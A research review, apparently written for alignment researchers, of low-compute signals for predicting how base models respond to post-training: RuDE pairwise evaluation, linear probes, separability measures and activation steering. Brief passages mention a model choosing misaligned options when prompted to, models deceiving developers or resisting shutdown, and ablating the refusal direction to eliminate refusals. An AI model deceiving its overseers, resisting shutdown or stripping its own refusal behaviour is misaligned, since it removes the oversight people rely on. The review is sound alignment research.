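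GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. It could evidently distinguish the two options in both cases. A model can therefore recognise good behaviour without tending to choose it, and the other low-compute signal measures only recognition.

### How RuDE builds and scores a pair

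RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation) tests whether a base model can tell a good answer from a slightly worse one. Li and colleagues, who developed it, hypothesise that models which do this well before post-training will write better answers after it. They reason in part that DPO has less to change if a base model already assigns higher probability to the better answers.

The method starts with a request and a rubric, which is a checklist of things the answer must contain or avoid. The requests come from four public benchmarks: HealthBench for medical advice, PRBench for law and finance, AdvancedIF for complicated instructions and WritingBench for creative writing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks it against every item in the rubric, and Gemini revises it until it passes.

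In the next step, controlled degradation, Gemini writes a second answer of about the same length that breaks a chosen set of rubric items and satisfies all the others. The set has one, three or five items, or at most three for WritingBench. GPT-4.1 checks that the answer breaks exactly the chosen items, and Gemini tries again if it does not. The team discards an example if it still fails after five rounds, which happened with under 3% of the good answers and about 8% of the flawed ones. This left 28,683 pairs. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with the labels on 92.

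Two simpler methods did not work. In one, the team sampled 32 natural answers to each request and paired the best with the worst, but even GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27% of the time. In the other, a model rewrote one passage of a good answer to insert a mistake. It was easy to spot where the rewritten passage met the original text, and base models of 30 and 235 billion parameters scored almost the same, 79% and 81%.

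In one of the published pairs, a hospital pharmacist asks for the right dose of gentamicin for an 85-year-old with a heart infection and poor kidney function. Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Both answers advise against it, recommend ampicillin with ceftriaxone instead, and give the same fallback dose. They differ on one rubric item. Only answer A includes a question about local patterns of antibiotic resistance, so A is the correct choice.

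The example also shows how fine these distinctions can be. B recommends checks on allergies, hearing and hydration that A leaves out. GPT-4.1 passed A on the rubric item even though the item also mentions institutional guidelines, which A never asks about.

For a request *x* with good answer *y*⁺ and flawed answer *y*⁻, let ℓ_θ(*y*|*x*) be the log-likelihood that base model θ gives to answer *y*, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score over *N* pairs is

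S_dis(θ, T) = (1/N) Σ 1[ℓ_θ(y⁺|x) > ℓ_θ(y⁻|x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the good answer is more likely and 0 if it is not. If a model gave answer A a log-likelihood of −410 and answer B one of −402, the gentamicin pair would add nothing to its score.

In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues put both answers into one prompt, labelled A and B in random order, after two solved examples, and had the model choose. When they swapped the labels on AdvancedIF, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 68.5% to 59.9%. The score would not have changed if it were based on the likelihood of each answer given only the request. The published scores therefore come from a multiple-choice test much like that of Tice and colleagues, not from the likelihood comparison in the formula.

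### Correlations with the vendors' post-trained models

Li and colleagues tested 16 base models, from 4 billion parameters to a trillion, using about 100 GPU-hours in total. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first, averaging 79% on the easiest pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B came last with 41%. The team then compared each base model's RuDE score with the performance on each benchmark of its instruct version, the post-trained model that its developer had released.

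The paper's headline result is a correlation above 0.9, but only one of the four benchmarks reached that. The table includes both Spearman's correlation and Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Benchmark | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| PRBench | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| WritingBench | 0.62 | 0.63 |

These correlations are still useful, and RuDE was more consistent than perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity's correlation was 0.93 on AdvancedIF but only 0.04 on HealthBench.

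The correlations may not show what a developer needs to know, because these models were post-trained with many different recipes. Even within the Qwen3 family, the 8B and 14B models are the original releases, while the 4B, 30B and 235B instruct models come from a later update. Li and colleagues argue that RuDE's success despite this variety makes it more convincing. That would be right if the quality of the recipes were unrelated to the quality of the base models, since the variation would then only add noise. But a company with the money and skill to pretrain an excellent base model can probably also post-train it well. The correlation would then partly reflect differences between companies, which would not help any one of them choose among its own checkpoints.

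The outcome is also a final score rather than an improvement. A base model that already knows a lot of medicine will probably do well on HealthBench after almost any reasonable post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* measured this effect on mathematics problems, separately for two base models. The best signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. Those results compare problems rather than models, but a signal's apparent predictive power can be inflated in the same way whenever the final score includes the model's starting ability.

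*What Will Post-Training Fix?* estimated the highest correlation any forecast could reach, about 0.9, from the agreement among eight post-trained versions of one base model and among ten of another. RuDE's test has only one instruct version per base model, so it cannot show how close its correlation of 0.66 on HealthBench is to the maximum.

### How much of the ranking is size

Larger models generally do better both on RuDE and after post-training. The published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.92 between a base model's total number of parameters and its average RuDE score, or 0.94 using only the HealthBench pairs. A developer could therefore get nearly the same ranking by sorting the models by size.

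What matters is whether RuDE predicts anything that size does not. A partial correlation measures this. With *x* for the RuDE score, *y* for the outcome and *z* for size,

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

For HealthBench, RuDE's correlation is 0.66 with the outcome and 0.94 with model size. After controlling for size, the correlation between RuDE and the outcome would be 0.64 if size correlated with the outcome at 0.5, but only about 0.01 if size correlated with it at 0.7. RuDE would therefore add a lot to a prediction based on size in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Li and colleagues compare RuDE with knowledge benchmarks and perplexity, but the most important comparison is with parameter count.

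RuDE scores are most informative where they don't track model size. Seed-OSS-36B, from ByteDance, scored 71%, above both Qwen2.5-72B and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. Qwen3-4B scored 54%, compared with 41% for the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B.

The RuDE team tested the second of these disagreements in a controlled trial, training Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench for 200 steps with the same RL recipe. The base models had scored 64%, 54% and 41% respectively on the HealthBench pairs, and they ranked in the same order after training. Qwen3-4B also learned faster than Qwen2.5-7B. The shared recipe makes this better evidence than the vendor comparison.

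The trial was very small. Three models would finish in the predicted order one time in six by chance, and only the pair of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B tests whether RuDE predicts better than model size. Choosing the newer generation would also have ranked that pair correctly. The RL rewards came from rubrics, as did the test, so the trial does not show that RuDE would rank the models correctly under SFT, DPO or a different kind of reward.

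### Why some models score below 50%

Guessing between two answers gives 50%, but several models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 50% on every benchmark at every level of difficulty. Qwen3-8B scored 21% on the hardest finance pairs, less than half the rate expected from guessing, though Li and colleagues describe this score as near-random. When the flawed answer broke only one rubric item, all 16 models together averaged 53% on AdvancedIF and between 47% and 50% on the other benchmarks.

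Sampling noise alone does not explain these low scores, because the paper's confidence intervals for Qwen2.5-7B exclude 50% on all four benchmarks, even for the easiest pairs. One possible cause is that models did not always give a valid letter. If a share *v* of the answers is valid and a share *a* of those is correct, the score is *v* × *a*. A model that guessed at random but produced a valid letter only 83% of the time would score about 41%, which is Qwen2.5-7B's average. The examples average more than 11,000 tokens, so a small model could easily fail to produce a valid letter at the end. Counting the invalid answers would show whether this explains the low scores.

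Another possibility is that some models systematically choose the flawed answer. The prompt for controlled degradation tells Gemini to state the error with complete confidence in polished, professional language and to hide it in the middle of the text. A base model that has learned to associate this style with quality may choose the flawed answer for that reason. The same association might explain why a 30-billion-parameter base model picked the better of two natural answers as little as 7% of the time.

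Li and colleagues checked for position bias by swapping the two answers in every AdvancedIF pair, and the average score changed by only 0.6 points. This check cannot detect position bias, because the good answer was already in a random position. A model that always chose A would score about 50% both before and after the swap. A better check would count how often a model picks the same answer in both orders.

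RuDE probably measures format-following to some extent, at least in the smaller models. Post-training does teach models to follow a format. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, one base model often failed to finish with a final answer in the required form, and RL improved its scores partly by correcting this. But nearly any post-training recipe will fix the format, so better format-following is a poor reason to choose one base model over another. The comparison would be especially misleading if only one candidate's midtraining had included multiple-choice questions, because that candidate could score higher without being any better at judging answers.

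### Whether the Compliance score measures safety

Li and colleagues sort rubric items into four groups: Competence, Content, Control and Compliance. Compliance looks the most relevant to alignment, and the paper describes high scorers as safe and helpful. But it combines the separate qualities of safety (including refusing harmful requests), persona (keeping to an assigned role or tone) and utility (giving the user practical help).

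For a harmful request, the most helpful answer may be the least safe. A base model could score high on Compliance by recognising helpful answers and well-played characters, even if it does badly on refusals. The published scores are also uncertain, because two tables in the paper disagree. Kimi-K2's Compliance score is 58.1% in one and 56.0% in the other, and the columns appear to have shifted.

None of the four outcome benchmarks tests for misaligned behaviour. HealthBench comes closest, since bad medical advice can hurt people, but a model that gives careful medical advice might still deceive its developers or resist shutdown. RuDE's results are therefore evidence about the quality of a post-trained model's answers, but they do not establish whether RuDE can predict how often the model will misbehave. Testing that would require pairs of answers, one aligned and one not, and a set of base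 models that all receive the same alignment training.

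## Measuring how separable a concept is in the model's activations

A base model that does badly on RuDE's test may be unable to judge the answers, or just unable to give a valid letter. Linear probes avoid this ambiguity because they work on the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to answer. They also take little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 57 checkpoints of two open base models in about six hours on a laptop.

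Researchers hope that a model with a clean internal distinction between good and bad behaviour will be easier to push towards good behaviour. This assumes that clean separation makes a behaviour easier to steer, and that a model that is easier to steer is also easier to post-train. Comparisons between concepts within one model provide good evidence for the first assumption, but there is very little evidence that separability can rank base models by how easy they are to align.

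### Collecting activations and fitting the probe

The procedure starts with pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Reblitz-Richardson used sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Plain sentences suit a base model, but single words can reveal the label. A classifier that only counted words, without a language model, could label 86% of these sentences correctly. He therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word determines the label, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The word-counting classifier labeled 63% of these correctly.

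The researcher then chooses which token's activations to record, and at which layer. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at the answer letter, in layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2-7B-Chat. These choices have to stay the same across the models being compared. If the models differ in depth, it is fairer to compare layers at the same fraction of the depth than layers with the same number.

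Next, the researcher fits the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* on some of the pairs and scores the probe on the rest, keeping both halves of each pair in the same set. Held-out data is essential because, with 4,096 numbers per activation vector, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 texts perfectly, even with random labels. Braun fitted two classifiers to 1,000 activations and measured separation on the same 1,000. The classes barely overlapped even for behaviours that were hard to steer, so this separation is weak evidence of how the model represents them.

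A stricter test is to train the probe without one kind of text, then test it on that kind. Reblitz-Richardson's harder pairs come in four kinds, in which the moral question turns on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. In the final OLMo-2 1B model, a probe trained on three kinds classified the fourth with 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for word counting. The kinds have almost none of the words that decide the moral question in common, so the probe must have found something more general than vocabulary.

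### Control tasks

A probe can also learn a task by itself from whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They worked with parts of speech and gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. No language model has any reason to represent such labels, and a probe can get them right only by memorising words. Their measure is

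selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

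Ranking representations by selectivity can also reverse their order on accuracy. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words. The ranking of two checkpoints could reverse in the same way.

A control task must assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as the deciding word in each sentence. If every test sentence is new and has its own random label, no probe can do better than chance, so the control is uninformative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, omits this requirement and describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs.

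Some researchers object to selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no good reason to penalise a probe for memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A difference in selectivity between two checkpoints might therefore come from how clearly each one encodes individual words. Reporting task accuracy and control accuracy, along with a word-counting baseline, is safer than reporting only the difference between them.

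### Four measures of separation

Probe accuracy is the simplest measure:

accuracy = (held-out texts classified correctly) ÷ (all held-out texts).

The discriminability index d′ measures the gap between the classes relative to their spread. Projecting every activation onto one direction turns each text into a single number. If the two classes have means *m*₊ and *m*₋ and variances *s*₊² and *s*₋², then

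d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √[(s₊² + s₋²)/2].

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses all the dimensions at once. Let *μ* be the mean activation of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones, and let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariance matrices of the two classes. Then

SNR = ‖μ‖² / [tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋)],

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances along every dimension.

Directional agreement measures whether the pairs all differ in the same way. With Δᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair *i*,

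agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(μ, Δᵢ).

It is 1 if every difference points in the same direction and close to 0 if they point in many different ones. If all the differences have the same length *L*, it equals ‖μ‖/L, which is small when differences in opposing directions cancel out in the average μ.

Accuracy has a ceiling, and d′ doesn't. If both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

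| d′ | Accuracy | Expected errors in 200 test texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 62 |
| 2 | 84% | 32 |
| 4 | 98% | 5 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.3 |

Suppose three checkpoints have d′ values of 2, 4 and 6. The first two differ in accuracy by 14 points, but the last two differ by only two points, which is four or five errors in 200 texts. A developer comparing accuracies would probably call the last two equal, although the gap between the classes is 50% larger in the third checkpoint than in the second.

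SNR is harder to compare between models of different sizes. If the activations vary equally in all *D* dimensions, then SNR = d′²/(2D), so a model with twice as many dimensions has half the SNR for the same d′. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, but the SNR still depends on dimensions unrelated to the concept. Sampling error also lengthens *μ*, which adds about 1/n to the SNR when there are *n* independent pairs, so every model should be measured with the same number of pairs.

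### Evidence that separability predicts steerability

The broadest evidence comes from *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026). The study used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its 38 multiple-choice datasets covered personality and attitudes (26), safety (7) and truthfulness (5).

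For each dataset and layer, they computed *μ* from half of the questions and used it as the steering vector. On the other half, they added *λμ* to the activations at a range of strengths *λ* and measured how much more the model favoured the target answer. Steerability is the slope of that preference against *λ*. They then correlated steerability with several measures of separation:

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
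|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to separate the two classes, and intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. Neither predicted steerability as well as SNR.

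The controls rule out two simple explanations for why SNR predicts steering. Some datasets might be both well separated and easy to steer at every layer, so the dataset control compares each dataset only with itself at different layers. The layer control compares datasets at the same depth, in case some layers are better for every dataset. SNR remained predictive under both controls, although its rank correlation fell to 0.56 with the dataset control.

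Part of the correlation may follow from the definitions, because a longer *μ* both raises the SNR and gives a bigger push at every value of *λ*. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared length of *μ* alone on the personality datasets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full SNR reached 0.70 and 0.65. Length could therefore account for much of the correlation in the Qwen and Gemma models, but not in the Llama models. The published confidence intervals, often only a few hundredths either way, are probably too narrow, because neighbouring layers of one model are far from independent.

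To find out why SNR works, they also generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus 20 to 120 other active features, and measured how closely *μ* matched the known direction. Over 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the match was. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and it was unrelated to how much the features overlapped. They conclude that SNR predicts steerability because it reflects whether *μ* points in the right direction. The test was rather favourable to this idea, because the distance between the classes varied across runs, and a larger distance both raises SNR and makes *μ* more accurate.

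Braun reached a similar conclusion with 36 datasets on behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. He computed each steering vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved the model away from the target answer on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with a higher d′ along the steering direction, and for those with higher directional agreement.

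For the most steerable behaviours, the typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If the pair differences are similar in length, their directional agreement is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much. Braun tried seven formats, and some pairs of formats gave nearly unrelated steering vectors for the same behaviour, but the same behaviours stayed easy or hard to steer whichever format was used.

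All of these correlations are across concepts, within models that have already been post-trained, and neither study computes a correlation across models. Bhattarai and Alhanai do not report whether the models with higher average SNR were more steerable. Braun studied only one model, which Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) acknowledge as a limitation in a shorter version, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

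Separability measures may also be less useful for comparing models. Braun cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. If so, a measure could explain most of the variation among behaviours without helping to choose a model.

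### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Even within one model, a better probe does not always mean better control. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ μ,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes and *I* is the identity matrix. Here *λ* is a setting that picks the direction, not a steering strength. When *λ* is very large, the direction is simply *μ*, the difference between the class means. As *λ* shrinks, the direction tilts away from *μ* to avoid dimensions in which each class varies a lot.

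For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC (the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it) of 0.96 to 0.98. Using *μ* as the probe gave only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to *μ*. To compare directions, Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength for each one so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. On truthfulness, the best probe direction then had only 21% to 64% of the effect of *μ*. On sentiment, it did about as well as *μ*, but a direction between the two did better than either. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to *μ* as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

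For example, suppose that an activation has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9 within each class. The class means are 2 apart on the first coordinate and equal on the second. Along the first coordinate alone, d′ is 2 and accuracy is 84%. Because the coordinates share most of their noise, a probe can cancel much of it by subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which raises d′ to 4.6 and accuracy to 99%. But the second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, so a push along the probe's direction is partly wasted on it.

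A checkpoint's probe accuracy could therefore improve because the noise around a concept has become easier to cancel, even if the concept has no more influence than before on what the model writes. A developer who wants to control the model should at least measure d′ along *μ* as well as along the best probe.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, and 65% to 79% when measured by d′, which has no ceiling. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, which was a smaller share than the probes kept of AUROC in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance, but the results suggest that models differ less in how a concept can be read from their activations than in how it can be changed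 by steering. If so, probes may be a poor way to tell models apart.

### Why a concept can be readable but unused

A probe is trained to find any direction that separates two classes, whether or not the rest of the network responds to it. Suppose the later layers depend on an activation *h* only through *u·h*. If the probe's direction *w* is perpendicular to *u*, the probe can classify perfectly, but moving *h* along *w* does not change the output.

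*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), for example, tested how well probes separate harmful prompts from benign ones in three base checkpoints and their aligned versions. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base checkpoints and 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned models, so most of the ability to recognise harmful requests was present before the models were trained how to respond to them.

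*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 through 25 stages of pretraining and post-training. A linear probe for moral content scored 100% at every stage, but the direction that controls refusal mostly formed in post-training. The closest equivalent in the base model was the difference in activations between requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. Its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction was only 0.155, and it didn't rise over 13 late pretraining checkpoints. Removing the refusal direction from the finished model reduced its refusals from 25% to zero, while the moral probe still scored 100%.

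He then swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see what influenced refusal. About three-quarters of the influence came from outside the directions that represent moral content. This causal test used 42 pairs of requests and one model, and a smaller check suggested that Llama's refusals do draw on moral content more broadly. For OLMo-3, at least, measuring moral separability in a base checkpoint would reveal little about what determines the finished model's refusals.

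### Comparing base models and checkpoints

A few studies compare separability between base models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on five areas of morality, such as care and fairness, and found significant linear separation in all 35 combinations. The strength of the separation varied widely, so it could in principle be used to rank models. But post-training changed it in ways that depended on the training pipeline, so the ranking may not last.

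Model size is a confounder here, as it was for RuDE. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained probes on models of different families and sizes to tell positive from negative emotion. The results supported its hypothesis that a model needs a large enough activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. A higher probe score might therefore mean only that a model is bigger.

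Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids that problem, but accuracy soon reaches its ceiling. In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy on Reblitz-Richardson's simpler moral pairs reached 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at step 36,000. He looked for later changes by adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it took to bring accuracy below 60%. This noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7, mostly because the overall size of the activations changed. After he corrected for that, it rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Unlike uncorrected noise tolerance, d′, SNR and directional agreement do not change when all the activations grow by the same factor.

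Noise tolerance can differ with training data even when probe accuracy is nearly the same. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on non-moral prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise, even after correcting for activation size, although its difference from the copy trained on fables was barely significant. The experiment did not test whether any of the copies was easier to align.

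Sam and colleagues' comparison is the closest test of that. The model with the cleanest separation was the safest with SafeBeam but not with ordinary sampling. Li, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in OLMo-1B's pretraining data and combined probes with detoxification.

### Pretraining frequency and linear representations

One possible reason the data mixture affects separability is that a model needs to see a concept often enough to represent it in a simple way. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using facts such as which city is a country's capital. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, because the training data of all three is public.

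For each type of fact, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* approximates the model's computation with a single linear map, *o ≈ Ws + b*, from the activation *s* for the subject (France) to the activation *o* for the answer (Paris). It estimates *W* and *b* from eight examples, then uses the map to edit the subject's activation and counts how often the model switches to the intended new answer. This rate, called causality, is a stricter measure than probe accuracy because the representation has to affect the output.

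In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in pretraining. Causality was reliably above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The same pattern held across eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and depended on the number of appearances so far rather than the stage of training. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to be sure.

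A model can also answer correctly without such a representation. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Testing only the model's answers would have missed the low causality.

The relationship partly carried over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts word frequencies from OLMo-7B's linear representations, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an answer had appeared in GPT-J's training data were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used the probabilities of GPT-J's answers instead. The advantage was much smaller when they fitted the statistical model on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo (49% compared with 41%).

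These results suggest how two data mixtures could produce models with different separability. If one mixture contains few examples of manipulation, the model may not form a clean direction for it, and a smaller model would need more examples than a larger one. But the study covers only facts, which are easy to count because they link one name to another. Honesty and toxicity have no such pairs of names, and nobody knows whether they have similar thresholds. Merullo and colleagues also observed frequencies without changing them, so facts that appear often may be easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency.

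## Measuring how well steering works on a checkpoint

A probe can find a concept that has no influence on what the model writes. A steering test checks for that influence directly by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. It doesn't change the weights, so it still takes little compute. But the result depends on choices about layer, strength and question format, and a choice that suits one checkpoint can make another look impossible to steer.

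### Running a steering test

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering on four instruction-tuned models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Each question had two opposite answers. The difference between the model's activations for the two answers, averaged over the questions, gave a steering vector at each layer. Raj used separate sets of questions to build the vectors, choose the settings and run the final test.

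The next step is to choose a layer. Raj tried every layer at strengths of +1 and −1, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Testing every model at the same depth would therefore have put some at a disadvantage.

With the layer fixed, the researcher sweeps the strength *α* and plots the behaviour against it. Let B(α) be the average probability of the target answer, counting only the two answers on offer. The gain is

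G(α) = B(α) − B(0).

Raj also measured accuracy on three capability benchmarks at each strength, and ruled out any strength at which the pessimistic end of the confidence interval showed a loss larger than a set budget *ε*. The final score is

G*(ε) = the largest G(α) for which the capability loss is at most ε.

The final step tests the chosen layer and strength on new questions, with no further tuning. The average gain barely changed, from 0.125 on the questions used for selection to 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Capability was harder to preserve. When the limit on capability loss was one percentage point, only 9 of the 24 chosen interventions still had a reliable gain and an acceptable loss on new data, compared with 40 of 55 at three points and 43 of 56 at five. Raj notes that sampling error may explain some of the failures at the one-point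 limit.

A simpler summary is the slope of behaviour against strength, which Bhattarai and Alhanai used, but it works only where the relationship is close to a straight line. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of a concept follows an S-curve as the strength increases, so the slope depends on the range of strengths tested. The gain at equal capability loss avoids this problem and does not depend on the units of *α*. It is also more stable than the ratio of gain to loss, which becomes very large when the loss is close to zero.

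An early base-model checkpoint that scores near 25% on four-option questions is already close to chance, so its score can barely fall and it could stay within any budget for lost capability. Perplexity on ordinary text is a better check, because even a weak base model can predict text. It can also reveal damage that benchmarks miss. Among Raj's interventions with a three-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, with larger rises for stronger pushes.

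The researcher should also test steering on free-text responses. In Raj's free-text tests, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour should therefore test suppression itself, because a model that is easy to steer in one direction may not be easy to steer in the other.

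### Why one fixed strength is unfair

Suppose typical activations have length 50 in one checkpoint and 200 in another. A push of length 10 is 20% of the first length but only 5% of the second, so the second checkpoint may look harder to steer simply because the push was smaller relative to its activations.

Such differences are common. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation lengths grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested, and followed different patterns even within one model family. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that activation lengths in OLMo-3 also vary over a single pretraining run, especially early on. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied two open series of 7-billion-parameter models, and found the clearest effects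 with a coefficient of about 10 for Crystal and about 3 for Amber. The paper did not investigate why. If the steering vectors were equally long, activations about three times as long in Crystal could explain the difference.

A fairer unit is the relative strength, which is the length of the push divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / (average ‖h‖).

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed how much the unit of steering strength can matter. They steered Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed layer and coefficient, steering seemed to work better as the models grew, but the same coefficient produced a push of from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model.

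When Wu and colleagues used relative strengths, and chose each model's layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, the trend with size was no longer significant. Typical effects were about 7 to 17, and the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase with size is still possible. The effect did vary between model families. Among four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 7.0 for Ministral to 21.0 for Gemma 2, although some of these models were instruction-tuned and Qwen3 was not.

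The sweep should cover a sensible range of strengths. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a model that handles images and text, activations were about seven times as long as the steering vectors, so a relative strength of 1 would have pushed the model about seven times further than any contrast in the data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) swept relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which covers both gentle and extreme pushes. Wu and colleagues found that the effect first rose with strength and then fell as the push began to damage the output, so testing only one strength could measure one model at its peak and another well past it.

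Steering at the same relative strength may disturb one checkpoint more than another. This is another reason to compare checkpoints by their gain at equal capability loss.

### Steerability during pretraining

The study by She and colleagues is the most direct attempt to follow steerability through a pretraining run. They took a Crystal checkpoint every 15,000 steps and tried to steer each one towards anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust.

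ChatGPT wrote 1,500 short scenarios, such as someone cutting into a queue without apologising. The researchers paired scenarios for one emotion with scenarios for another, and asked the model about the intensity of the emotion. They recorded the activations at the last token and took the difference within each pair. Principal component analysis then gave the direction *v* along which these differences varied most. For a new scenario *s* with activation *h(s)*, the Intervention Detector (ID) score at a given layer is

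I(s) = h(s) · v.

A high score is supposed to mean that the model represents the emotion along a direction that steering can use. To test this, the researchers added 40 times *v* to each of the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the model's replies. They used a coefficient of 40 throughout, although elsewhere they report that about 10 works best for Crystal.

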